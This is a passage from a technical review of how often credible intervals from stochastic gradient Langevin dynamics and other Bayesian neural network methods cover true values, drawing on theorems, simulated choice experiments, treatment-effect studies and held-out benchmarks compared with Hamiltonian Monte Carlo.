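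The first result is of limited use, because the limiting distribution for the average is centred on the true average plus the mean of the noise, which is the mean of the outcomes. An analyst could get the same interval, $\bar y \pm 1.96/\sqrt n$ for noise of variance 1, without a network. The result for the average square is more useful. The obvious estimate without a network, the mean squared outcome minus 1, has an interval 22% wider than the network's when the true average square is 1. But this theorem requires a smoothness above half the number of inputs, so a function of ten inputs needs more than five derivatives.

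Wang and Ročková leave open the case of averages with unequal weights, so their results do not cover average marginal effects. They also leave computation and uncertainty about the whole function to future work.

Sun, Song and Liang (2021), in *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning*, replace the exact zeros with a mixture of two Gaussians, one wide and one extremely narrow. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true distribution of the data even when the number of inputs grows exponentially with $n$, and that the method finds the right sparse structure. Concentration means that draws end up close to the truth, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, because an interval can be close to the truth and still exclude it. Sun and colleagues leave calibration for later work. *Sparse Deep Learning* (2021) addresses it for a network's prediction at a single input, proving that the prediction is asymptotically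 Gaussian, so that one can construct the kind of interval that SGLD users want.

The priors in these theorems are far from the ones SGLD users choose. For a network with two hidden layers and 10,000 weights, fitted to 1,000 observations, the conditions of Sun and colleagues require the narrow Gaussian to have a standard deviation below $10^{-17}$, up to a constant. An SGLD step has to be smaller than about four times the square of that standard deviation, or the weights in the narrow component diverge. For a dense network with an ordinary Gaussian prior, none of these theorems shows that a 95% credible interval for a function value covers the true value 95% of the time.

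### Is coverage the right standard?

Some statisticians take this gap as a reason to stop reading the posterior as a measure of uncertainty at all. Melev and Kauermann start from the fact that Bayes' rule solves an optimisation problem. Among all distributions $q$ over the parameters, the posterior minimises

$$E_{\theta \sim q}\big[-\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\big).$$

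The first term favours parameter settings that fit the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, penalises distance from it. The sum equals $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)) - \log p(D)$, which is smallest when $q$ is the posterior.

This problem does not account for how much the answer would change with a different dataset. Modellers can also change the loss, the divergence or the weight between them, and each choice has its own optimal distribution. For instance, multiplying the divergence by $T$ gives a tempered likelihood. With a very wide prior, this produces the coverages in the temperature table, which range from 16% to 99.99% even though each distribution is optimal for its own problem. Melev and Kauermann therefore treat the posterior as a weighted ensemble of models. They interpret a 95% credible interval as containing the answers of 95% of the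 ensemble, which is separate from whether it contains the truth.

The optimisation argument proves less than they suggest. Bayes' rule solves a minimisation problem, but it is also the rule for conditional probability, so anyone who accepts the prior and the likelihood has to accept the posterior as a statement of uncertainty. Their stronger argument is that, for overparameterised networks, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem no longer ensures that the choice of prior has little effect, and nobody knows how to choose the prior well.

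Melev and Kauermann propose judging a prior by the coverage of its prediction intervals, either on average over datasets or in the worst case, and then adjusting the intervals. Using a separate dataset, they move the end points outwards along the quantiles of the predictive distribution until at most the permitted share of outcomes falls outside. In a linear regression with 20 coefficients and 30 observations, unadjusted 90% intervals never reached 90% coverage, and their coverage fell to about 50% when the prior was centred far from the truth. The adjusted intervals reached 90% coverage for moderately wrong priors. Like conformal prediction, the method adjusts only intervals for future observations, not those for the function or its slopes. Melev and Kauermann have not yet bounded the error from choosing the quantile on a finite dataset.

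Bayesians can answer that they never aimed for coverage at a fixed truth, because a coverage rate averages over datasets that nobody observed, whereas the posterior conditions on the one in hand. In a textbook example, two measurements come from a uniform distribution that extends 1/2 on either side of an unknown $\theta$. The range between them contains $\theta$ in half of all datasets, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval. If the measurements are 0.8 apart, however, $\theta$ must lie between them, so the posterior probability is 100% even though the confidence level is still 50%. Anyone who had to act on these data would use the posterior probability.

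Harris and Breheny proved that Bayesian intervals also have nominal coverage on average over the prior. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) proves a version of this result for regressions with many coefficients. If the coefficients are drawn from the prior, the credible intervals have nominal average coverage in the limit. The theorem also gives the average coverage when the coefficients come from another distribution, but that coverage need not be nominal.

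Both sides need a correct likelihood, because the averaging argument fails without one. If an analyst assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, a 95% interval under a flat prior has 67% coverage at every true mean, and therefore also on average over true means. The two sides disagree about the prior. The Bayesian reply is convincing when the prior describes real knowledge, such as the spread of an effect across earlier studies, but the usual Gaussian prior on a network's weights doesn't describe knowledge of that kind.

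Anyone who runs a 5% hypothesis test by rejecting values outside a 95% interval needs that interval to reach its stated coverage, whether they are Bayesian or frequentist. The test's false rejection rate equals the rate at which the interval misses the true value.

### Corrections for a wrong likelihood

The most direct correction replaces the posterior covariance with the sandwich covariance, $J^{-1}VJ^{-1}/n$. The analyst estimates $J$ and $V$ from the fitted model and rescales the draws around their centre to have this covariance. In the Gaussian example with a true variance of 4, this doubles every draw's distance from the mean and restores 95% coverage. For a large network, $J$ is huge and not invertible, so the correction is practical only for a few parameters, such as those of the last layer.

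Stochastic gradients can partly correct for a misspecified likelihood without further adjustment, because the noise in a batch comes from the data and not from the assumed likelihood. In the Gaussian example of the previous section, plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.02 matched the posterior when the model was correct. If the true variance is 4 instead of the assumed 1, the batch noise has four times the variance and the draws have variance $4/N$. The resulting interval covers 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the exact posterior interval. Negrea and colleagues prove more generally that, for regular models with many observations, the average of the iterates at a large fixed step size has a covariance proportional to the sandwich covariance, and that this result is not sensitive to the tuning.

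Another correction is to calibrate the temperature. Statisticians working with generalised posteriors adjust $1/T$, the power to which they raise the likelihood, and call it the learning rate, though it is unrelated to the learning rate of SGD. For one parameter, the right temperature is $V/J$, which is 4 in the example. With several parameters, the ratio can differ between directions, and then no single temperature corrects them all. For a single quantity, an analyst can choose the temperature by resampling the dataset many times, recomputing the interval for each copy (with SGLD, each copy needs its own chain), and adjusting $T$ until 95% of the intervals contain the original estimate.

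The posterior bootstrap produces draws without running a Markov chain. For each draw, the analyst gives every observation a new random positive weight and trains the model to minimise the weighted loss. For a Gaussian mean, each draw is a weighted average of the data, and the draws have a variance of about $4/n$ when the true variance is 4, whatever variance the model assumes. A thousand draws from a network take a thousand training runs, which is feasible for a small choice model but not for a large one.

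All three corrections change the interval's width but not its centre, so they do not correct the bias from a prior that is too smooth. They also estimate the noise from the model's errors on its own training data. A linear regression with 20 coefficients and 30 observations leaves residuals with only a third of the true noise variance, and a network that fits its data perfectly leaves no residual variance. Its gradients are zero for every observation, so the estimate of $V$ is zero and the sandwich interval has zero width. Reweighting the observations does not move the solution either, because a network with no error on any observation minimises the loss however the observations are weighted.

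## Simulations in which the true value is known

No theorem guarantees that a 95% credible interval from an ordinary dense network contains the true function value or effect 95% of the time, so researchers have to measure how often it does. They choose a true function, simulate many datasets from it, compute an interval from each and count the intervals that contain the true value. Villarraga and Daziano did this for SGLD in a simulated choice experiment. With 1,000 observations, average coverage was 97% for a network built around a linear model and 81% for an ordinary fully connected network.

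### How precisely a simulation measures coverage

Real data cannot replace the simulation. A traveller's choice depends on the utility of each option and on noise, and nobody observes the utility or its slope. There is also only one real dataset, whereas coverage is the rate at which intervals contain the true value over repeated datasets.

Some studies simulate only the outcomes for real inputs, or treat a large real dataset as the whole population. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) used 19 real datasets as populations. They fitted a regression to each full dataset, took its coefficients as the truth, and counted how often credible sets from 100 small random subsets contained them. This tests inference about the coefficients of a regression the analyst has chosen. It provides no true value for the slope of the function that generated the data, because that slope is unknown even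 with the full dataset.

An estimated coverage rate has a sampling error of its own. If the true coverage is $c$ and the study simulates $R$ datasets, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{R}}.$$

With 100 datasets and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is 2.2 percentage points. Physicists can often simulate more datasets. *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* (2026), for example, uses 2,000 simulated experiments, which reduces the standard error to 0.5 points. The last column of the table gives the true coverage at which every interval would still contain the true value in 5% of studies.

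| Simulated datasets | Standard error at 95% coverage | True coverage compatible with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 points | 74% or more |
| 20 | 4.9 points | 86% or more |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 97% or more |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 99.7% or more |

Small simulation studies can make coverage look better or worse than it is. In *Generative Modeling* (2025), 90% intervals for an average treatment effect contained the true value in 16 of 20 simulated datasets, or 80%. A method with exactly 90% coverage would do that badly or worse in about 13% of such studies, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

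In a simulation study with 100 datasets, a method with exactly 95% coverage has an observed coverage between 91% and 99% about 97% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 93% from 95% takes about 1,000 datasets, and SGLD needs a separate chain for each one. Checking several quantities in the same dataset helps less than the number of intervals suggests, because one unusual dataset can cause all the intervals to miss their true values.

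### SGLD intervals in a simulated choice experiment

Villarraga and Daziano simulated people who choose among three alternatives. Each alternative has five attributes, drawn from standard Gaussian distributions, and each person has five yes-or-no characteristics. The utility of an alternative is the sum of a linear part, a nonlinear part made of a third-degree polynomial and a hyperbolic tangent, and the random noise that the standard logit model assumes. Only some attributes enter the nonlinear part. The simulation has 100 datasets with 1,000 observations each and 100 with 10,000. The coefficients are the same in every dataset, but the attributes, characteristics and noise are new in each.

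The quantities of interest are four marginal rates of substitution between the first attribute and each of the others, averaged over people. The true averages are known because the true function is known.

Three models went through this procedure, each with 5,000 passes over the data. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units. Villarraga and Daziano's structured network adds networks of the same size to a linear model. The conditional logit is the linear model alone.

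| Model | Observations | Average coverage | Lowest coverage among the four ratios | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured network | 1,000 | 97.0% | 94% | 71.0% |
| Structured network | 10,000 | 96.5% | 94% | 79.0% |
| Fully connected network | 1,000 | 80.8% | 78% | 70.0% |
| Fully connected network | 10,000 | 93.0% | 91% | 78.0% |
| Conditional logit | 1,000 | 74.5% | 54% | 72.5% |
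| Conditional logit | 10,000 | 62.3% | 24% | 72.9% |

The structured network's intervals achieve their nominal coverage. The eight coverage rates lie between 94% and 99%, within the range expected from chance alone. Coverage for the ratio involving the third attribute was 99% at both sample sizes, so those intervals may be slightly too wide.

With 1,000 observations, all four coverage rates for the fully connected network's intervals are between 78% and 84%, far lower than chance would explain. If the errors are Gaussian, coverage of 81% could mean that the intervals are centred correctly but only about two thirds as wide as they should be. It could also mean that they have the right width but their centres are systematically off by 1.1 standard deviations. These problems call for different remedies, and coverage rates alone are not enough to tell them apart.

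With 10,000 observations, the four coverage rates for the fully connected network range from 91% to 94%. All four are below 95%, though each is compatible with it. The extra data may not account for all of the improvement. The chain made 5,000 passes through the data at both sample sizes, so if the batch size was the same, it took ten times as many steps on the larger dataset. A longer chain covers more of the posterior, which by itself would widen intervals that were too narrow.

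The logit has coverage of 92% and 93% for the ratio of the two attributes whose true effects are linear. For the ratio involving the third attribute, whose effect is highly nonlinear, coverage drops from 60% to 24% as the dataset grows, because the logit is misspecified and its intervals narrow around a wrong value. Its accuracy barely changes, which shows that the extra observations do not improve the model.

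If the logit's error stayed constant and its interval narrowed in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, coverage of 60% at 1,000 observations would fall to less than 1% at 10,000. The actual drop is smaller, so either the error shrank or the intervals narrowed more slowly than an exact posterior's would. SGLD with a constant learning rate can cause this slower narrowing, but we cannot check whether it did here without the step sizes and interval widths.

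Accuracy does not reliably indicate coverage here. With 1,000 observations, the logit predicts best but has the worst intervals, and the structured and fully connected networks differ by one percentage point in accuracy but 16 percentage points in coverage.

### Utilities and averages

Villarraga and Daziano also plot 95% credible bands for the utility as a function of each attribute. The structured network's bands contain the true curves at both sample sizes. The fully connected network's bands miss them, although its average curve follows their main changes of direction and improves with more data. The logit's bands are very narrow and miss the true curves even for attributes with linear effects.

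A model can have good intervals for a ratio of coefficients and poor ones for the utility itself. Choices depend only on differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to all three changes no predicted choice. A band for the level of one utility can miss the true value for that reason alone, but the constant doesn't affect slopes. The logit probably misses the linear effects because the nonlinear terms it leaves out act as extra noise, which shrinks all its coefficients towards zero. This shrinkage largely cancels when one coefficient is divided by another.

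### Why the structured network does better

The structured network writes the utility of alternative $j$ for person $i$ as

$$v_{ij} = \alpha_j + x_{ij}^\top\beta + q_{ij}^\top\gamma + \sigma_1\,\mathrm{BN}\big[f(x_{ij}, q_{ij})\big] + \sigma_2\,\mathrm{BN}\big[g(x_i, q_i)_j\big],$$

where $x_{ij}$ holds the attributes of the alternative and $q_{ij}$ a learned summary of the person's characteristics. The first three terms are an ordinary logit. The network $f$ sees one alternative at a time, and $g$ sees the attributes of all of them, so it can represent substitution between alternatives. BN is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's output to mean zero and variance one within each batch. The scales $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ therefore determine directly how much nonlinearity enters the utility. If both are zero, the model is a logit.

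The two-stage training frees the nonlinear layers only after the simple part has converged, so the chain starts from the assumption that utility is linear. The chain did move away from that assumption in the simulation, since the structured network's intervals contain the true values of the two strongly nonlinear ratios at least 94% of the time, compared with at most 60% for the logit's intervals.

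Villarraga and Daziano also penalise the scales, which amounts to a zero-centred Gaussian prior. With their penalty of 0.0001 on the summed loss, as they write it, this prior has a standard deviation of 100, so it hardly constrains the scales. The starting point and the architecture probably account for most of the effect. The simulation does not separate the two, because it has no run of the structured network from an ordinary random start.

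As described, the model also has no exact posterior. The hidden weights have no prior, and rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can leave the network's output unchanged, so the posterior density is constant along infinitely long curves and its total mass is infinite. The distribution of the draws must therefore depend on where the chain starts and how long it runs. Batch normalisation also departs from the theory, because it makes a person's predicted utility depend on who else is in the batch, which biases the batch gradient.

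None of this invalidates the coverage rates. With the architecture, starting point and run length used, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. This supports the procedure as a whole, but it is not evidence that SGLD samples the posterior accurately.

### How far the result generalises

The simulated truth suits the structured network. It contains a linear part of exactly the form the model assumes, and Villarraga and Daziano chose the nonlinear part so that the linear model alone would reach about 70% accuracy. They did this to be fair to the logit, but it also means that a sampler starting from the linear model starts close to the truth. The earlier Gaussian example, in which a prior centred on zero worked well only for true means near zero, illustrates the risk. A fair test of the structured network would include true functions for which the linear start is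 badly wrong, such as one where an attribute's effect changes sign across the population. The published simulation uses one true function, so its coverage rates apply only to that function.

The intervals are for averages over people, which are easier to cover than individual effects because errors in different people's slopes partly cancel. In theory for smooth functions, intervals for averages also have better coverage than intervals for values at a point. The simulation does not test intervals for individual values, which Villarraga and Daziano report in their applied studies of New York and Swiss travellers.

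The paper has no table of interval widths, which matters because a method can reach 97% coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. The plotted intervals do narrow with more data. The simulations also use only one sampler setting, so a reader cannot tell whether halving the step size or doubling the run length would change the coverage.

Finally, there is no comparison with exact sampling, which would show whether the fully connected network's 81% comes from SGLD or from the posterior itself. This comparison is easy in small models. *Simulation-based Inference via Langevin Dynamics with Score Matching* (2025) tests a Langevin sampler on a regression with 11 parameters, where the true posterior is available, and compares the sampler's credible bands with those of the true posterior. A fully connected network with hundreds of thousands of weights would need a full-batch sampler and far more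 computation, repeated for each of 100 datasets. A test on the same simulated choices would take less computation with a network of a few dozen units, for which exact sampling is feasible.

### Samplers with an accept/reject test

Bieringer and colleagues measured the coverage of credible balls for whole functions using MALA, its batch version (stochastic MALA) and their corrected batch version.

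In the linear example, 200 observations come from a line with intercept and slope 0.5, plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. Each sampler discards its first 1,000 steps and then saves every hundredth step until it has 100 draws. Over 100 repetitions, all three samplers had 100% coverage. The average radius of the ball was 0.1176 for MALA, 0.1548 for stochastic MALA and 0.1167 for the corrected version, so the correction removed the excess width that the batch test introduced.

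The coverage is perfect because the temperature is too high. Bieringer and colleagues set the inverse temperature $\lambda$ to $n$ for MALA, but the correct value at this noise level is $50n$. The sampler thus runs at a temperature of 50, which makes the ball about seven times too large, so it almost never misses the true value. A 95% ball should have a radius of about 0.122 at that temperature, close to the measured radius, and 0.017 at a temperature of one. This experiment therefore compares the samplers' widths but does not test whether any of them would reach 95% coverage at the correct temperature.

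Their second experiment uses a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, 10,401 parameters in all, and 10,000 observations of a curve with noise of standard deviation 0.02. The chains start from weights that an ordinary optimiser has found. The credible balls have a nominal level of 99.5%, and all of them contained the true function. Their average radii depend on the share of the data in a typical batch:

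| Share of data in a batch | MALA | Stochastic MALA | Corrected stochastic MALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0014 | 0.0135 | 0.0077 |
| 30% | 0.0011 | 0.0037 | 0.0022 |

The correction reduces the radius by about 40% in both rows, but the ball is still two to five times as large as MALA's. This is useful evidence about the drawbacks of the batch test.

The experiment by Bieringer and colleagues is weak evidence about coverage. It uses only ten chains per setting, which they describe as identical chains, not as chains on ten fresh datasets. Even ten successes on independent datasets would be compatible with a true coverage of 74%. The temperature is again high, about 1,250 for MALA. Each chain supplies 20 draws, so the 99.5% quantile is essentially the largest of 20 distances, and a ball of that size holds on average only about 95% of the posterior even if the draws are independent.

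The test also leaves out the hardest region, the gap between −0.2 and 0.2 where there are no training inputs and the draws should spread out. The distance between the estimate and the truth is computed only at inputs from the regions with data.

### A Bayesian last layer

Franssen and Szabó tested their method in a larger simulation, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size. The method trains a network on half the data and computes a posterior only for the output weights. They used ordinary dense networks and gradient descent, so the experiment is closer to practice than their theorem.

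The two true functions are infinite sums of cosine waves, and both are rough. Without inflation, the 95% credible balls contained the true function in none of the 1,000 repetitions, for either function at any of the four sample sizes. The table gives the results for the harder function. Its second column is the average distance between the posterior mean and the truth, divided by the average radius of the ball.

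| Observations | Error relative to radius | Coverage, no inflation | Coverage, radius × $\sqrt{\log n}$ | Coverage, radius × $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0% | 83% | 93% |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 0% | 69% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.3% | 100% |

The posterior itself is too narrow. The sampler cannot be the cause, because the draws come from an exact formula. The posterior is computed as if the features that the network learned from the first half of the data were fixed and correct, so errors in those features shift the centre of the ball without widening it. The mismatch grows with more data, since the radius shrinks by a factor of 4.6 from 1,000 to 50,000 observations, while the error shrinks by a factor of only 2.9.

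Multiplying the radius by $\log n$, which is 6.9 at 1,000 observations and 10.8 at 50,000, restores coverage for both functions. This multiplier is much smaller than the $\log^3 n$ in the theorem, but it is still larger than necessary in large samples, where coverage reaches 100%. An analyst with real data would not know which multiplier to use, because the right one depends on the unknown function. Bands for the maximum error over all inputs behaved the same way, with zero coverage before inflation.

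SGLD samples the hidden layers too, so its intervals can include uncertainty about the features, but only if the chain moves far enough to change them. A short chain that starts at a trained solution may leave the features almost unchanged and give intervals that omit most of this uncertainty.

### Treatment effects

Simulations of treatment effects also provide evidence, mostly on methods related to SGLD. *Extended Fiducial Inference for Individual Treatment Effects via Deep Neural Networks* (Kim and Liang, 2025) uses stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample each observation's unobserved noise instead of the network's weights. A second network maps each noise sample and the data to a set of parameters for the outcome model, and the spread of these parameter sets gives the interval.

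In a linear model with one treatment and four other variables, the sampler's 95% intervals for the average effect covered the true value in 95% of 100 datasets at each of three sample sizes. A standard method that models both the outcome and the chance of treatment had coverage of 93% to 96%, with intervals of similar length. The differences could be due to chance, so the simulation shows that the sampler works in a simple model but not that it is better than the standard method.

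Kim and Liang then model the treatment effect with a network of two hidden layers of 10 units, trained on 500 observations. Here the intervals are for the difference between one person's two possible outcomes, which includes noise. Coverage over 20 datasets was about 96%. For people with neither outcome observed, the intervals were 5.61 wide on average. The noise alone would require a width of 5.54 even if the effect function were known exactly, so this coverage is a weak test of the method's uncertainty about that function.

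Fang and Liang (2026), in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Causal Inference with Missing Confounders*, also use stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to fill in unobserved variables that affect both treatment and outcome. They quantify uncertainty about the treatment effect by refitting the model to resampled data (a bootstrap), so their intervals are not a test of posterior draws.

Coverage of individual effects is often below 95% even for Bayesian models that do not use neural networks. *B-SLIM* (2026) compares two regression-tree models on a benchmark with real inputs and simulated outcomes. Over 100 datasets, their 95% intervals covered 93.0% and 91.4% of the true individual effects, and the intervals had to be 10.5% and 18.6% wider to reach 95%. In *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025), intervals from a kernel-based model with ten inputs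 and 1,000 experimental observations covered the true individual-level effect 83% of the time. These figures suggest that the structured choice network's 97% coverage for averages would probably not hold for individual slopes.

### Noise in the centre and bias

An interval can also miss the true value because its centre is noisy or biased, and two simulations of non-Bayesian methods each show one of these problems. *SAUSS* (2026) fits choice models with stochastic gradients and builds confidence intervals around the final estimate. That estimate varies with the data sample, the random batches and the simulated gradients. Intervals that account for all three sources of variation had coverage between 93.8% and 96.2%.

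Simpler intervals, which account only for the sampling of the data, did almost as well up to 20,000 observations, where the algorithm made hundreds of passes over the data. With more data and the same number of updates, the algorithm's noise became a large part of the error. Even after 5.12 million updates, the simpler intervals covered the true value only 84% to 95% of the time. The same problem arises in SGLD when the chain is short.

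*Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (2025) shows the effect of bias on coverage. In a logistic model with 400 observations, the estimated standard error of the function was 0.51 and the actual spread of the estimates was 0.49, so the intervals were about the right width. Coverage was only 90% because the network's estimates were biased, and deeper networks did no better, at about 91%. A better sampler would not remove this kind of bias.

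## Benchmarks on held-out data

The true function in a simulation is an invention, and real data avoid that weakness. In a typical benchmark, the researcher trains a network on part of a real dataset, computes a 95% prediction interval for each remaining observation, and counts how many outcomes fall inside. With $n$ held-out observations and intervals from $L(x_i)$ to $U(x_i)$, the measured coverage is

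$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[L(x_i) \le y_i \le U(x_i)\big].$$

This is a fair test of prediction intervals but a poor test of intervals for the function itself.

### How noise hides a wrong interval

Take again noise with standard deviation 1 and a network whose estimate of $f(x)$ is typically off by 0.3, but let the posterior draws have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of almost zero. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, the coverage of the two 95% intervals is

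$$\text{outcome: } P\!\left(|Z| < 1.96\,\tfrac{\sqrt{1+0.1^2}}{\sqrt{1+0.3^2}}\right) \approx 94\%, \qquad \text{function: } P\!\left(|Z| < 1.96\,\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}\right) \approx 49\%.$$

The coverage of outcomes drops by less than one percentage point, although the reported uncertainty about the function is three times too small. A benchmark needs about 2,200 held-out observations for a drop of that size to equal two standard errors. The usual split of the Boston Housing dataset, a standard benchmark, holds out about 51 of its 506 rows, which gives a standard error of three percentage points.

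Even that small drop in the coverage of outcomes can disappear, because analysts usually estimate the noise variance from the model's errors on separate validation data. Those errors include the error in the estimated function, so their variance here is 1.09 instead of 1. Using 1.09 as the noise variance raises the coverage of outcomes to 95%, but the interval for the function still contains the true value 49% of the time.

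Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, showed that prediction intervals can have good coverage on held-out data even when intervals for the underlying curve do not. They tested dropout and the bootstrap, which retrains the network on resampled data, in 100 simulations. Each simulation drew 1,000 training observations from a smooth curve with noise of standard deviation 0.2. In every simulation, both methods' prediction intervals had close to their nominal coverage on the test set. But the 80% intervals for the curve contained the true value in all 100 simulations at some inputs and almost never at others.

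The good coverage of outcomes was nearly automatic. For the bootstrap, Sluijterman and colleagues estimated the noise by subtracting the bootstrap's variance for the function from the squared validation errors. The prediction interval adds that variance back, so its average width is about right even if the variance is wrong. For dropout, they tuned two settings until 68% prediction intervals were correct on validation data. SGLD users who choose a noise level or a temperature in the same way would also get good coverage of outcomes, even if their intervals for the function were wrong.

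Coverage on a test set can also favour the wrong method. When training inputs were scarce in the middle of the range, the bootstrap's intervals for the function widened there, as they should, while dropout's were narrowest there. Yet dropout's 80% prediction intervals came closer to their nominal coverage, covering 83% of outcomes against the bootstrap's 87%.

Even when the true function is known, one dataset may not be enough to measure coverage. Take the model $y = ax + \text{noise}$ and an interval for $a$ with exactly 95% coverage. Multiplying its end points by $x$ gives an interval for the function at every input. If the interval for $a$ contains the truth, so do the intervals at all nonzero inputs, and if it misses, they all miss. The share of nonzero inputs covered is therefore either 100% or 0% in any one dataset, and it averages 95% only over repeated datasets.

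### Marginal and conditional coverage

Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, distinguish three quantities that papers often call coverage. Test-set coverage is the share of test outcomes inside the intervals for one training set. Marginal coverage, $P(Y \in C(X))$, averages over training sets, inputs and outcomes. Conditional coverage, $P(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x)$, averages over training sets and outcomes at a fixed input.

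A method can have good marginal coverage but poor conditional coverage. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.5 for half of all inputs and 1.5 for the other half, and a method predicts the mean perfectly but reports an interval of ±2.47 around it for every input. The interval contains 95% of outcomes overall, but almost 100% at the less noisy inputs and 90% at the noisier ones.

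In a simulation that Sluijterman and colleagues based on Boston Housing, 80% prediction intervals from dropout and the bootstrap both had average coverage somewhat above 80%, but coverage at a typical input was 17 to 18 points away from 80%. For the intervals around the underlying function, the typical gap was about 20 points with dropout and 38 points with the bootstrap. The bootstrap's intervals for the function were less than half as wide as dropout's and covered it too rarely.

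Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) point out in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* that no method can guarantee conditional coverage in general without assumptions about the data. An analyst who needs conditional coverage for particular inputs has to rely on the model being right for those inputs.

### Step size decides whether SGLD reaches 95%

Measuring marginal coverage takes many training sets, so Staber and Da Veiga simulated 500 for each of four regression problems. They compared 14 algorithms on networks with 2,651 to 20,501 parameters and ran most of the algorithms at ten step sizes. Accuracy is the share of the variance in test outcomes that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

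The next table shows results for the problem in which the test inputs lie within the range of the training inputs. The two middle columns use the step size with marginal coverage closest to 95%, and the last two use the most accurate step size.

| Method | Coverage, step tuned for coverage | Accuracy | Coverage, step tuned for accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 97% | 0.93 | 71% | 0.96 |
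| Preconditioned SGLD | 94% | 0.29 | 99% | 0.95 |
| SGLD, control variates updated during the run | 97% | 0.99 | 91% | 0.99 |
| Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99% | 0.96 | 99% | 0.97 |
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 0.99 | 88% | 0.99 |
| SWAG | 20% | 0.99 | 3% | 0.99 |

SGLD can reach nominal coverage, but not at the step size most analysts would choose. They normally tune for accuracy, which gives SGLD 71% coverage. Its two settings differ in accuracy by only 0.03, so a search based on accuracy alone is unlikely to find the one with better intervals.

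Preconditioned SGLD reached 94% coverage at a step size where it explained less than a third of the variance in the outcomes, so its intervals were valid but uninformative. The same was true of SGLD with control variates fixed at the starting solution, which had 94% coverage at a step size where its mean squared error was about 1,000 times the variance of the outcomes. The chain had presumably drifted too far from the starting solution for the control variates to work.

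Deep ensembles did best overall, with 95% coverage and an accuracy of 0.99 at the same setting, but their coverage dropped to 88% at their most accurate setting. These results are also for the best of ten settings, chosen in hindsight using 500 datasets, and an analyst with one dataset cannot make that choice reliably. Staber and Da Veiga found that SGLD's test-set coverage varied so much between training sets that it was often near 95% at a setting whose marginal coverage was far lower. They suggest estimating marginal coverage by resampling the training data, which for SGLD means rerunning the chain on each resample.

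In a second problem, some test inputs lay outside the training range. SGLD, its cyclical variant and deep ensembles still predicted well but had difficulty reaching 95% coverage, because their intervals did not widen enough away from the training data.

### Comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Low coverage on held-out data can come from the posterior or from the sampler. Comparing the intervals with those from a long run of full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo distinguishes these causes, which is not possible from the number of held-out outcomes inside the intervals alone.

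In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao and colleagues evaluated eight approximate Bayesian methods and two alternatives, dropout and ensembles, on problems small enough to plot. In one regression, the training data had a gap between −1 and 1. Probabilistic backpropagation, one of the approximate methods, had the same average prediction as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but far less uncertainty in the gap. Its average test log-likelihood, a standard score that is higher when a method gives the observed outcomes higher probability, was −0.25, better than the −0.42 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The true curve happened to run close to the average prediction, so probabilistic backpropagation scored better by leaving out uncertainty that the exact posterior contained.

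In the other regression, a third of the test inputs came from a region with only two training points. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the intervals were 95% prediction intervals.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.85 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGLD | 0.86 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.18 | 86% | 2.62 |
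| Ensemble | 0.90 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Dropout | 1.45 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.92 | 32% | 0.81 |

Intervals from the exact posterior fall nine percentage points short of 95% coverage, and SGLD loses another eleven points. SGLD's intervals are 23% narrower than those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with almost the same prediction error, which is the pattern theory predicts for a chain that explores too little. The two methods' errors differ by only 0.01, so prediction error does not reveal the bad posterior here.

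Coverage can also be a misleading score. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has the same 86% coverage as the reference, but its intervals are 46% wider and its predictions are worse. Probabilistic backpropagation's intervals are barely wider than the 0.78 needed to cover the noise alone, so they include almost no uncertainty about the function.

Izmailov and colleagues (2021) also compared SGLD with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using networks of realistic size. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run on CIFAR-10 took 720 draws after burn-in and required computation equal to more than 60 million passes through the data, while the SGLD chain took 10,000 passes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had better accuracy and log-likelihood than both SGLD and an ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews. SGLD's predicted probabilities clearly differed from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's, but they were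 about as close to them as a deep ensemble's and closer than those of variational inference with independent weights.

That result undercuts a common argument for SGLD, that it samples the posterior while an ensemble only imitates it, because neither approximated the posterior better on these networks. Staber and Da Veiga found something similar on small regressions. Deep ensembles came closest to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo overall, and the predictions of SGLD with updated control variates were about as close.

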